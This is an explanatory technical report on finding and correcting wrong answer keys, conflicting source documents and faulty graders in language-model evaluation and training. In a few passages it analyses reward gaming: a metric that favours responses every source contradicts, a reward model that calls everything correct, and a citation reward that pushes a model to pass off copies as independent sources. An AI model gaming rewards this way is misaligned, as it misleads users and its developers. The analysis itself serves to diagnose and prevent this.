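$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

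For $n = 100$ this gives 2.95%. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, and $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, so the limit is roughly $3/n$. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean items, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

A sample with no errors is weaker evidence of a correct answer key than it looks. If 2% of the answers were wrong, about 13% of random samples of 100 would still contain no errors.

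The formula assumes that the items are independent. *VeRA* (2026) generates new versions of competition mathematics problems and uses programs to compute the answers. An expert audit of 209 versions found no errors, which gives a limit of 1.4%. But the 209 versions came from only 149 families, and all versions in a family share one answer program, so a single bug could make several answers wrong. Counting each family once raises the limit to 2.0%.

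The formula also assumes a single attempt. If the true error rate is 3%, one sample of 100 will show no errors about 5% of the time, but at least one of two samples will show none 9% of the time. Anyone who keeps drawing samples until one shows no errors will get a limit that is too optimistic. This matters less for Zhu and Kang, who changed the judge's instructions between samples and so tested a revised procedure the second time. A larger sample does not help with errors that the inspectors fail to recognise.

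### Correcting 600 database queries by hand

Zhu and Kang took their example of errors that people had made in ordinary work from BIRD, a text-to-SQL dataset. Each item pairs a question in English with a reference query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The grader runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. A reference query can easily run without error but answer a slightly different question. For example, a query meant to count last year's customers might count their orders instead, so anyone who ordered twice is counted twice.

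Zhu and Kang randomly sampled 600 items from BIRD's training set. One team member proposed a correction for each faulty item, and a second checked it independently. They repeated this until the correction passed, bringing in a third person when the two disagreed. They corrected 372 items, or 62%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Models they trained on the corrected items did better than models trained on the originals.

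Only two items needed the third person to settle a conflict. The corrections may have been good, or the second person may have tended to accept plausible corrections. *From Small to Large* guards against that tendency by instructing its second reviewer to defend the published key, and that reviewer rejected 11 of the 136 objections. A developer with two experts could give them similarly opposed roles.

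BIRD's test questions have the same problem on a smaller scale. Zhu and Kang evaluated their models on 498 test items after an outside group, Arcwise, had corrected 161 (32%) of them. Two members of the team checked the corrections and found them sound.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts in subjects from mathematics to ancient languages. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and the exam's contributors, explains how they chose the questions. Question writers first tried each question on leading models. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it. From more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this check.

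A question with a wrong key passes this filter almost automatically, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of them passed, those 3,500 would make up 27% of the 13,000 that got through. Human reviewers then had to find the wrong keys, but the exam's makers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question.

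FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of them and outside experts to check the answers to the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

The exam's makers have lower figures. They recruited university students to solve a sample of 200 questions in full, removed or revised the problematic types of question, and repeated the exercise with 200 others. They put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found about 18% disagreement, or 25% if a single expert's dissent counts. The makers argue that a lone reviewer may not know the decades-old paper that settles a question,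 and that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and don't appear in the literature.

These arguments explain part of the gap. But an unpublished result would normally leave an answer without published support, whereas published work contradicts the 30% of answers that FutureHouse counted. Even if the rate were 15.4%, about one question in six or seven would be open to dispute.

Zhai and colleagues, from the Chinese company Alibaba, went through all 2,500 questions. Experts and models checked the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and 668 items passed unchanged. The team repaired another 1,143. For each repair, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, and internal experts chose one or combined them. The remaining 689 are still uncertain, and the team published them with a note of the expertise needed to settle each one. Some repairs changed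 only the worked solution, so fewer than 1,143 of them corrected a wrong answer.

Among the 1,832 items that failed the first check, the recorded answer was wrong for 36.8% of those in mathematics and 38.2% of those in biology and medicine. About two thirds of the answers in chemistry and computer science were right. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the team could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers, but most of the others were uncertain rather than demonstrably wrong. Error rates for the whole exam are lower, because these figures cover only items that had failed the check.

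GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on the items whose question or answer Zhai and colleagues had corrected, and from 33% to 43% on the full text-only exam. Some of the increase may come from the method, because models helped to check answers and suggest repairs, which could favour answers that models tend to give. The exam's makers have also produced a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, now includes that version in its main index and lists the original exam as a legacy evaluation, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* methodology.

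### Which questions to check first

Questions that every model fails are a good place to start looking for wrong answers. In VQA v2, where ten people answered each question, at most three of them gave the official answer for 13% of all questions, but for 53% of the questions that all models failed. Free-form official answers are more likely to be wrong than yes/no answers, and database queries seem to be worse than either. School mathematics is safer, but Stanford AI Lab still reports an error rate of up to 5% in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school problems, with 88 flawed questions in total. After corrections, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place among the models compared.

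Making existing questions harder also introduces errors. *VeRA* produced 2,299 harder versions of its source problems, and only 1,733 (75%) passed the first expert audit. Another 454 were usable after repairs.

In training, a wrong key does more damage when it matches a mistake the model sometimes makes. If no sampled answer matches the key, the question only wastes computing time. Typically, most of the model's answers to a damaging question agree with each other and a few match the key. But a hard question with a correct key produces the same pattern when the model usually gets it wrong, and such questions are some of the most useful to train on. Automatically deleting every question with this pattern would remove much of the best material along with the errors, so an expert's time is best used checking these questions.

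## Detecting and correcting contradictions between source documents

An expert who doubts a reference answer will usually check the document it came from. That does little to show which answer is correct if a second document supports an incompatible answer to the same question. This is called a source conflict, and whoever wrote the answer key may have read only one of the two documents.

Even a single encyclopaedia contradicts itself fairly often. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 single facts at random from the English Wikipedia of November 2024 and searched the rest of it for passages that contradicted them. Their system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The true rate is probably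 higher because the system misses some contradictions. At a rate of 3.3%, a question that combines three facts has almost a 10% chance of including at least one that is contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia.

Contradictions between Wikipedia articles also affect datasets built on them. FEVEROUS is a collection of claims labelled by whether Wikipedia supports them. For 7.3% of its "supported" claims, another article has contrary evidence, so an annotator who had opened that article could have given the opposite label. The figure for AmbigQA, whose questions are meant to have one answer each, is 4.0%. Commercial data sources contradict each other too. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) studied stock and flight data because they expected it to be fairly clean, and were surprised by how much the sources disagreed.

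### Why documents disagree

The simplest conflict is a contradiction, where two documents give incompatible values for the same fact, so at least one is wrong. One Wikipedia article in Semnani and colleagues' study gives 1492 as the year François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born and 1515 as the year he received the title of Châtellerault, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492. Perhaps an editor entered his birth year by mistake.

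Other documents disagree because they were written at different times. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage. The results gave 35, 37 and 38, and each number may have been right when it was written.

Differences of scope or definition are easy to mistake for contradictions. A search for "When did Toyota first come?" returned 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the years belonged to different events, and the question didn't specify which one it meant. Informed people also disagree about some matters, such as whether fasting benefits patients with diabetes, and further checking will not produce a single correct answer.

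The last kind of contradiction looks like agreement because several documents repeat one source's error. For example, the bridge opened in 1932, but a local history says 1931. If three tourist websites copy the local history and only the council's archive has the right year, four documents support the wrong year and one supports the right one, although only two people ever looked into the matter.

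Cattan and colleagues had two trained annotators label the results of 458 searches and settle their disagreements, and a third reviewed the labels. Of the 297 searches with some kind of conflict, 115 had compatible answers, 115 involved conflicting opinions or research, 62 involved outdated information, and only 5 involved a source that was simply wrong. The team picked queries that were likely to cause conflicts, so these numbers don't show how common each kind is on the web. The mix is different within Wikipedia, where more than half of the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues catalogued were numerical, and 23% of all the contradictions were between numbers that differed by exactly one.

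How to handle a conflict between sources depends on the kind of conflict. When Cattan and colleagues told a model which kind was present, the share of responses that handled the conflict appropriately rose by about 24 percentage points.

### From documents to a list of conflicts

Detection starts by splitting each document into single claims that make sense alone. For example, "He received it in 1515" needs the person and the title filled in before it can be compared with other documents. This step can introduce errors. To build a test set, Semnani and colleagues had GPT-4o split 10,000 passages into 89,300 claims, then kept the 1,880 for which a search found something that seemed to contradict them. When annotators compared those claims with the original passages, they kept only 955. Roughly half of the apparent conflicts began with a claim that misrepresented its own source. Such claims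 are over-represented in this sample because a garbled fact is more likely to contradict something, but these errors are still a good reason to store the original sentence with every claim.

The next step is to find other claims about the same point. Checking every pair among 89,300 claims would take about four billion comparisons. Searching for passages with a similar meaning cuts this to a few dozen per claim, and a second model can then rank the results by relevance. Checking an answer key only requires searching for passages that contradict its reference answers.

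A model then classifies each pair of claims as agreeing, contradictory or unrelated. Semnani and colleagues found that their systems often confused people or places with the same name. The systems also mistook rounded numbers, translated titles, and claims about different years for contradictions, the last because the year was lost when the text was split. It therefore helps to ask the model whether both claims could be true together, and to let it look up who or what each one refers to.

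The next step is to trace each claim to its original evidence by following citations, comparing wording and looking for the earliest version. Ten web pages that all rely on one press release count as one source. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao. All the answers had passed an automatic check against a reference answer, but in 85 of them (33.2%) the assistant cited several pages that led back to a single origin.

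Whatever remains goes to a person, who should see both passages in context, because people are good at judging contradictions but slow at finding them. Semnani and colleagues gave eight experienced Wikipedia editors a browser extension that highlights possible contradictions. The editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with search engines and chatbots, although every test article contained several.

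Current evidence is against letting a model settle the conflicts too, although it would be cheaper. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models revise their answers to numerical questions when told that a named source gives a different number. The models moved towards false claims about as readily as towards true ones, and moved further when the source was popular. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. Explicit instructions to assess the source first helped.

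Models are also unreliable at naming the kind of conflict. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared models on Cattan and colleagues' searches, and the best was right 70.0% of the time. Small, fast classifiers were right 50% to 67% of the time. When the team sent each classifier's least confident quarter of cases to the best model, 8 of the 11 combinations did about as well as that model alone, at roughly a third of the cost. The same method would work for choosing which cases a person sees, but no system did well on cases where a source was plainly wrong, which matter most for an answer key. The test included only four such cases.

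### How well the detectors work

In Semnani and colleagues' main test, the best system had an AUROC of 75.1%. AUROC is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen contradicted fact a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen consistent one, so guessing would score 50%. The system used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

Results look much better when the detector is given the documents. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's response into claims and compares each claim with each document separately. The detector labels each pair as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant, and a claim counts as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. On 2,293 test items, Gemini-3.5-Flash found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the items it flagged were real conflicts. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.94.

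The team inspected 50 of the detector's roughly 150 mistakes and found that the test's label was wrong in 28. The detector's true accuracy may therefore be higher than its score, though nobody checked the items where the detector and label agreed. Over half of the items come from datasets whose makers planted false passages in the documents, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

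Even with this accuracy, people still need to check the detector's flags. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the items without a conflict. These false alarms were a small share of the flags in the test because more than half the items had a conflict. In a collection where only 3.3% of the claims have one, the same error rates would mean that about 58% of the flags were correct. The result on Wikipedia was similar, with people confirming 23 of 44 flags (52%).

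ConflictScore has two totals. The count, CS-C, is the share of claims in a response that are conflicted. The ratio, CS-R, averages the following quantity over all claims, where $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the sets of documents that support and contradict the claim:

$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}$$

Lower is better for both the count (CS-C) and the ratio. If three documents support a claim and one contradicts it, the claim adds 1 to the count and 0.25 to the ratio. A claim that all four documents contradict isn't classed as conflicted, so it adds nothing to the count but adds the maximum of 1 to the ratio. A developer who rewarded a low CS-C would therefore give the highest reward to a response that every document contradicts.

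Neither total suits reports that present both sides. A sentence such as "one study found a benefit, another found none" may become two claims, each contradicted by at least one document. Liu and colleagues suggest this is one reason detailed instructions to attribute every statement didn't reliably improve scores in their experiment with reports on contested topics.

The method works better as a warning to the model. Liu and colleagues had four models answer questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, using the top ten search results. They then told each model which conflicts it had overlooked and let it answer again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points, though a more careful prompt alone achieved part of that gain. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model correctly answered that only importing and selling it are. It then changed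 its answer because most of the documents on the point were wrong and ConflictScore gives every document equal weight.

### Estimating which source is right

Truth discovery methods give sources unequal weight when it isn't known in advance which ones to trust. The problem is circular, because a source is reliable if its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for patient records, where each observer's error rate had to be estimated without access to the true answers. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the error rates.

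Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, describe a version for web sources:

1. Assume that every source is right 80% of the time.
2. For each question, calculate how probable each candidate answer is, given which sources support it.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gives.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

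For the second step, suppose a question has one true answer $v^*$ and $n$ possible false ones. A source with accuracy $A$ gives the answer $v$ with probability

$$P(v \mid v^*) = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } v = v^* \\ (1-A)/n & \text{if } v \neq v^* \end{cases}$$

If all answers start out equally likely and the sources are independent, each source multiplies the odds of its answer over any other by $nA/(1-A)$.

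Suppose a question has two possible answers, so $n = 1$. One source that is right 90% of the time gives the first answer, and three sources that are each right 60% of the time give the second. The first source contributes a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The other three contribute 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 each, or 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 together. The odds are 9 to 3.4, which makes the first answer 73% likely, although a majority vote would have chosen the second. If the three sources copied one another, they count as one source, so the odds become 9 to 1.5 and the probability rises to 86%.

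The result is different when a question has many possible false answers, as with a year or a price. If there are ten of them, the good source contributes 90 and each of the others contributes 15.

| Possible false answers | The three sources are independent | The three sources are copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 3.4 for the good source | 9 to 1.5 for the good source |
| 10 | 3,375 to 90 for the three | 90 to 15 for the good source |

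Three mediocre but independent sources are unlikely to give the same wrong year by accident, so if they agree on one year and a good source gives another, the odds favor their year by more than 37 to 1. If the three copied from one another, the odds favor the good source's year by 6 to 1. Numerical contradictions are the most common type in Wikipedia, and resolving them correctly can depend on knowing which sources copied from which.

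Shared mistakes are the best evidence of copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) gives the analogy of a teacher checking a multiple-choice quiz, who would suspect two pupils of copying if they gave the same wrong answers but not if they gave the same right ones. In the example with ten false answers, if all of them are equally likely, two independent sources that are each wrong 40% of the time would share a wrong answer on only 1.6% of questions (0.4 × 0.4 / 10), while a source and its copy would share one on 40%. *Data Fusion* (2015) uses this difference to calculate a probability of copying for each pair of sources. Because the calculation depends on which answers are wrong, such methods estimate copying and truth together. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that copying is harder to detect when several sites copy a common original or one copies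 from another copy.

### Where truth discovery fails

Undetected copying can reverse the estimated ranking of sources by accuracy. Suppose source A correctly answers 9 of 10 questions that each have two possible answers, source B correctly answers 6, and source C copies B. A and B disagree on five questions, and A is right on four of them. If the algorithm starts by assuming that each source is 80% accurate, the first round gives B's answer an 80% probability on each disputed question, because B and C outvote A. A's estimated accuracy falls to 59%, while B's and C's rise to 89%. After the second round, A is at 51% and the other two are at 98%. Each further round raises the probability of B's answers on the disputed questions, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake.

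A few verified answers would prevent this, because checking the five disputed questions would show that A was right on four. When Dong and colleagues set the starting accuracies using Freebase, an existing database of facts, instead of assuming 80% for all, their squared error in judging facts from the web fell from 0.131 to 0.063. With the 80% start, their most successful change to the model itself only reduced the error to 0.090. Freebase also supplied most of the labels for this evaluation, which may make the benefit look larger than it is.

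Mistakes in extracting claims can also distort a vote among sources. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, four web pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. Five programs of varying quality extract this fact from the pages, and counting every extraction as a vote produces a tie at 12 each. To address this, the team estimated the accuracy of the programs separately from that of the pages.

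The standard method also assumes that each question has a single true answer. That assumption suits plain contradictions, but the method will also choose one of the Toyota dates or one of the views on fasting. When a count changes over time, a page may just be out of date. A source's reliability also varies by subject, so giving it one accuracy figure is a simplification. Many sources provide too few facts to judge their reliability, and more than a billion of the pages in Dong and colleagues' data yielded only one fact each.

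Still, the method found good sources that a popularity ranking would have missed. Of 100 websites with an estimated accuracy above 90%, 85 passed a manual review, and only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank, a measure of popularity based on links. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 ranked in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. These results make language models' tendency to favour popular sources more worrying.

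For an answer key, truth discovery is most useful for deciding which document to check first. It can reasonably settle a conflict on its own only when the question has one answer, the odds strongly favor one candidate, and someone has established that the sources are independent.

### Choosing a correction

A developer can correct the reference answer, add a date or scope to the question, accept several answers, reward a response for reporting the disagreement, or drop the question.

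| Conflict | Usual remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain contradiction | Correct the answer from the original record | The "original" may itself be a copy |
| Different dates | Put a date in the question | The source may not say when its figure applied |
| Different scope or definition | Name the scope, or accept every valid answer | A false answer may slip in among the valid ones |
| Disputed matter | Reward an accurate account of the disagreement | The model may learn to hedge everywhere |
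| Copied error | Count the copies once, then correct the answer | Independent errors can look like copies |

Correcting the answer is right when someone can find better evidence than either document, such as the council's archive in the bridge case. Otherwise, dropping the question is better than going with the majority.

For questions whose answers change over time, Cattan and colleagues recommend that an assistant prefer the latest information. An answer key doesn't update when the facts change, so its questions need to specify a date, as in "How many countries had legalised same-sex marriage by the end of 2022?" Developers also shouldn't rely on a model to account for dates on its own, because Khatri and colleagues found that publication dates made no measurable difference to how their classifiers labelled conflicts.

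Accepting several answers works for an ambiguous question like "What does CI mean in the police?", since "CI" can mean "confidential informant" or "circle inspector". It shouldn't be used to avoid choosing between 1931 and 1932 for the bridge, because one of those years is false.

Rewarding a model for describing a disagreement between sources requires a rubric or a model grader. A model that earns points for saying "sources differ" on disputed questions may start to say it about settled facts, such as the date the Titanic sailed. The training set should therefore also contain questions on which the sources agree, with points deducted for unnecessary hedging. These should include some questions where the sources only appear to conflict, for example because one page gives "April 1912" and another "10th April 1912".

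Dropping a question does little harm when there are plenty of others, but some subjects lose more than the rest. Semnani and colleagues report the highest rate of contradictions for history articles, at 17.7%, and much lower rates for technology and mathematics. Even the mathematics rate, 5.6%, is above their overall rate of 3.3%, so they seem to have counted the categories differently, and only the order of the categories is informative. A developer who drops every conflicted question will still end up with less history in the training set.

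### A record that allows rescoring

Corrections are only useful for past training runs if someone can work out which scores they change. For each conflict, the record should contain:

- the question and reference answer before and after the change, with dates
- the conflicting passages, saved in full with the date of retrieval, and the original evidence behind each
- the kind of conflict, the decision, the reason for it and who made it
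- the version of the grader, and every response it scored.

Saved passages matter because sources change. Semnani and colleagues used a frozen copy of Wikipedia for this reason. They found that many labels in an earlier dataset, based on editors' warning tags, had become wrong because editors had since resolved the contradictions.

Saving the responses matters even more, because a developer can then rerun the grader with the corrected answer and see which rewards were wrong. In the earlier group of eight answers to the bridge question, correcting the key changes five scores. If the log contains only zeros and ones, the developer can't tell which five. Rescoring shows which runs used bad rewards and how many each used, but it doesn't undo the training.

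### Faithful answers and correct answers

An answer is faithful if it agrees with its source document, and correct if it agrees with the facts. When the document is wrong, a reward for faithfulness gives a higher score to an answer that repeats the mistake than to one that corrects it.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with one document, and five of the documents are wrong. In three of those five cases, the model can detect the error and give the correct answer. If it always repeats the document, it scores 100 out of 100 for faithfulness and 95 for correctness. If it corrects those three errors, faithfulness drops to 97 and correctness rises to 98. Training on faithfulness pushes the model towards always repeating the document.

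GRPO pushes the model strongly toward repeating the document's error. Suppose six of eight sampled answers to one of those three questions repeat the error and two are correct. Under a faithfulness reward, each of the six gets an advantage of +0.58 and each correct answer gets −1.73. A correctness reward would reverse both signs. The faithfulness reward penalizes each correct answer more when fewer of the sampled answers are correct.

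Rewarding faithfulness can still be worthwhile. If the documents are right 95% of the time and the model's memory only 60%, a model that learns to follow the documents will improve a great deal. But it can't become more accurate than they are, and it will gradually detect fewer of their errors.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, built a reward model that assesses a sentence's faithfulness to its source documents separately from its correctness. They collected 8,648 answers to 2,133 queries from Tencent's search engine and split them into 93,322 sentences. One annotator marked whether each sentence agreed with the supporting documents. Using the sentence, the documents and the first label, a second annotator searched the web and reference works, decided whether the sentence was true, and wrote a short explanation of how the two judgements related. The reward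 model learned to produce the faithfulness judgement, the reasoning and the correctness judgement in that order.

Their opening example is the question of when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The document gives 1949 as the year of publication, and the model answers that he wrote it in 1949, when he wrote it in 1948. The example is slightly awkward because the document is right and the model misreads it. A document that gave the wrong year of writing would better illustrate an answer that is faithful to its source but incorrect.

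False sentences, which made up only 13% of the total, were hard to spot. The full model reached an F1 score of 0.34 on them, compared with 0.32 for a model trained only on sentence-level correctness. It picked the worst of about four answers to a query 37% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Training the reward model further with reinforcement learning on correctness alone made it worse, because it could score well by calling nearly everything correct. Adding a reward for catching false sentences fixed this.

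The team then used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model, rewarding it with these correctness scores, with usefulness scores from a second reward model, or with both. GPT-4.1 judged the answers to 94 difficult search queries and 100 questions from CRUD, a public Chinese dataset. The table gives the number of answers in which every sentence was correct.

| Reward | Search queries (94) | CRUD (100) |
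|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48 | 66 |
| Usefulness | 53 | 76 |
| Correctness | 50 | 84 |
| Both | 59 | 86 |

The correctness score clearly helped on CRUD. On the search queries, correctness alone gained two answers, and the combined reward beat usefulness alone by six answers out of 94, which could be chance. Ma and colleagues didn't train a model on faithfulness alone, so these results don't measure how much damage such a reward would do, and the argument against it is based on the arithmetic.

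### Rewarding the use of several sources

A correct answer can also rest on poor evidence. Zhao and colleagues describe four responses that give the right year, 1945, and get full marks from a grader that checks only the answer. One cites two independent sources. Another cites three pages that share a single origin, a third ignores conflicting evidence, and the last cites a document that contradicts the answer as if it supported it.

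Their framework scores the evidence with a sequence of up to six checks and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Do those sources go back to at least two independent origins?
4. If the documents conflict, does the response acknowledge it?
5. Does the response summarise the agreement accurately, or attribute each side of a conflict to its sources?
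6. If there was a conflict, does the response weigh authority, date and internal consistency sensibly?

Each response's label is the number of the check it failed, or 7 if it passed them all. Of the 256 Yuanbao responses, only a third passed every check, and 12.5% failed because they missed a conflict.

Failures at the later checks were too rare in real answers to train or test a grader on, so the team built cases for each outcome. They started from real questions and search results, inserted documents where a case needed a conflict or a second source, and rewrote the answers. At first, a simple rule based on date format, length and tidiness identified 90.5% of the inserted documents with no false alarms, so a grader could have learned that rule instead of the task. To prevent this, the team matched the formatting to the surrounding documents, placed the insertions at random and added the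 same number of documents to every case. Three leading models and human experts then checked the 1,856 cases, and 1,160 remained as the benchmark.

A reward model with 4 billion parameters, trained on separate cases of the same type, gave exactly the right label for 83.9% of the benchmark. GLM-5.3-Flash, the best model tested without this training, reached 86.6% with 80 times as many parameters. Models given the same reinforcement training on ordinary answers scored 12.6 to 20.2 percentage points lower than those trained on the constructed cases.

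Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with this reward alone, on fixed search results. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged its answers to 512 questions before and after training. The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers with label 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. A good part of the gain came from the model learning to cite anything at all, since the number of answers that failed the first check fell from 186 to 20. Among answers that passed it, the average rose much less, from 3.88 to 4.32.

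The reward does not measure whether the answer is true. It converts the label $y$ to a score of $(y-1)/6$. If the only source for the bridge's opening is the council's archive, a response that correctly gives 1932 and cites it fails the second check and scores 0.17. If two historians had independently made the same mistake and no other document disagreed, a response that cited both for 1931 could score 1. The scoring also encourages dishonesty when all the documents share one origin, because an honest response can't get past the third check and a model can score higher only by presenting copies as independent sources. Zhao and colleagues say that their measure should accompany a check of the final answer, not replace it.

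## Testing rule-based checkers and test suites

The program that compares a model's answer with the reference answer can be wrong even when the reference answer is correct. Mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. Software tests often accept wrong programs, and in large projects they also reject many right ones. A developer can find both kinds of error before training by running the grader on answers already known to be right or wrong.

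### How a mathematics checker works

A typical checker extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it by removing formatting differences that don't affect its meaning, and compares the result with the reference answer. If the reference answer is 1/2 and the response ends with "Final Answer: 0.50", the program takes the text after "Final Answer:", drops the extra zero, and calculates that 0.5 equals 1/2. The checker in *Omni-R1* (2026), a project on reasoning with images and text, tries numerical comparison first, then algebraic equivalence, then cautious text matching.

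Extraction fails when the model leaves out the marker or when the program picks up the wrong number. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on graders, reports that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points.

Normalisation removes only the differences its programmer thought of. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a strict script rejected correct answers because of a box or a punctuation mark. The more tolerant library math-verify handled simple mismatches like these, but it compared answers incorrectly when they contained several separate ranges or several valid tuples.

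According to *Checking the Checkers*, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers.

### Proving a checker wrong without a human judge

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers without asking anyone to judge an answer. The method rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a full stop after 1/2. If the checker rejects the rewrite, that is a proven false negative. Other rewrites do change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a whole number, and if the checker accepts one, that is a proven false positive. The checker compares each rewrite with the original, so the proof holds even if the original is the wrong answer to its question.

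Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 answers. Existing datasets supplied 2,990 of the answers, and Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals were rare in the existing datasets. Some rewrites, such as adding a unit, are acceptable for one checker but out of scope for another, so Xin reported those separately and did not count them as errors. Four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts in all. The table covers the rewrites that kept the answer's meaning and were within each checker's scope.

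| Checker | Share accepted | Share with any verdict | Share accepted when there was a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison derived from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade of text, number and algebra checks | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| math-verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The last two rows come from the same library, which Zhu and Kang used to look for right answers in their dataset of supposedly wrong ones. Its two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Two laboratories using this library could therefore report quite different accuracies for the same model, and papers rarely mention the setting.

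The text comparison has the top score, 95.2%, but it rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, such as 2/4 for 1/2. Xin left these out of the score because they are outside the comparison's scope. Counting them would lower the score to about 87%, almost exactly the cascade's figure. A model in training that writes 2/4 gets no reward from the text comparison whether or not the score counts such answers, so a developer should choose a checker by the forms of answer that the training questions call for.

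Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the errors in math-verify's LaTeX setting and 74.1% in its plain-expression setting. Both settings accept one half written in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics, but reject it when a full stop or line break follows. This finding is useful because cleaning up the ends of answers is much easier than improving a parser for mathematical notation. However, about half of the rewrites in the LaTeX test changed only whitespace or punctuation, and their rejection rate (37.2%) was almost the same as that for rewritten sets (37.5%). The 93.0% therefore partly reflects the mix of rewrites, and real models won't produce the same mix.

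Crashes need their own column because they need a different fix from wrong verdicts. The cascade accepted every right answer it judged, but it crashed or otherwise returned no verdict on 12.7% of right answers, including all 634 rewritten sets. A developer who counted these as rejections might loosen a comparison that already works. The confusion is more dangerous with wrong answers, because a checker that crashed on all of them would appear to have a false positive rate of zero. If the training code turns a crash into a score of 0, the log should still record which zeros were crashes.

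### When 10,001 counts as 10,000

The cascade also contained a fault in the other direction. Its numerical step accepts an answer $a$ for a reference answer $r$ when

$$\frac{|a - r|}{|r|} \le 10^{-4}$$

The checker uses a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand, so the permitted error grows with the reference answer. For an answer of 100, the permitted error is 0.01, which is sensible for a rounded decimal. For 10,000 it is 1, so the checker accepts 10,001. For 250,000 the checker accepts anything within 25.

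Xin tested answers that were off by one against 1,287 reference answers. The cascade rejected every answer below 10,000 that it judged and accepted all 206 answers of 10,000 or more. The overall false positive rate of 16.0% does not show this threshold. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, where it is easy to count an endpoint twice or leave it out. On problems with large answers, the cascade would reward that mistake every time. The simplest fix is to compare whole numbers exactly and allow a tolerance only where the question asks for an approximation. A wider tolerance of one part in a thousand would even accept 1931 as the opening year of a bridge that opened in 1932.

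### Right answers that real models write

Artificially rewritten answers show which forms a checker wrongly rejects, but not how often a model writes those forms. For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 maths problems four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 of the boxed answers. Two language models then reviewed the rejected answers and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The team read 200 of those 87,000 and found one that the models had wrongly accepted.

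The 38% is a share of the rejected responses, not of all responses as the paper's abstract says. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million responses. If most of the responses the checker did not reject were right, it rejected roughly one in ten right answers, which fits the range in *Checking the Checkers*.

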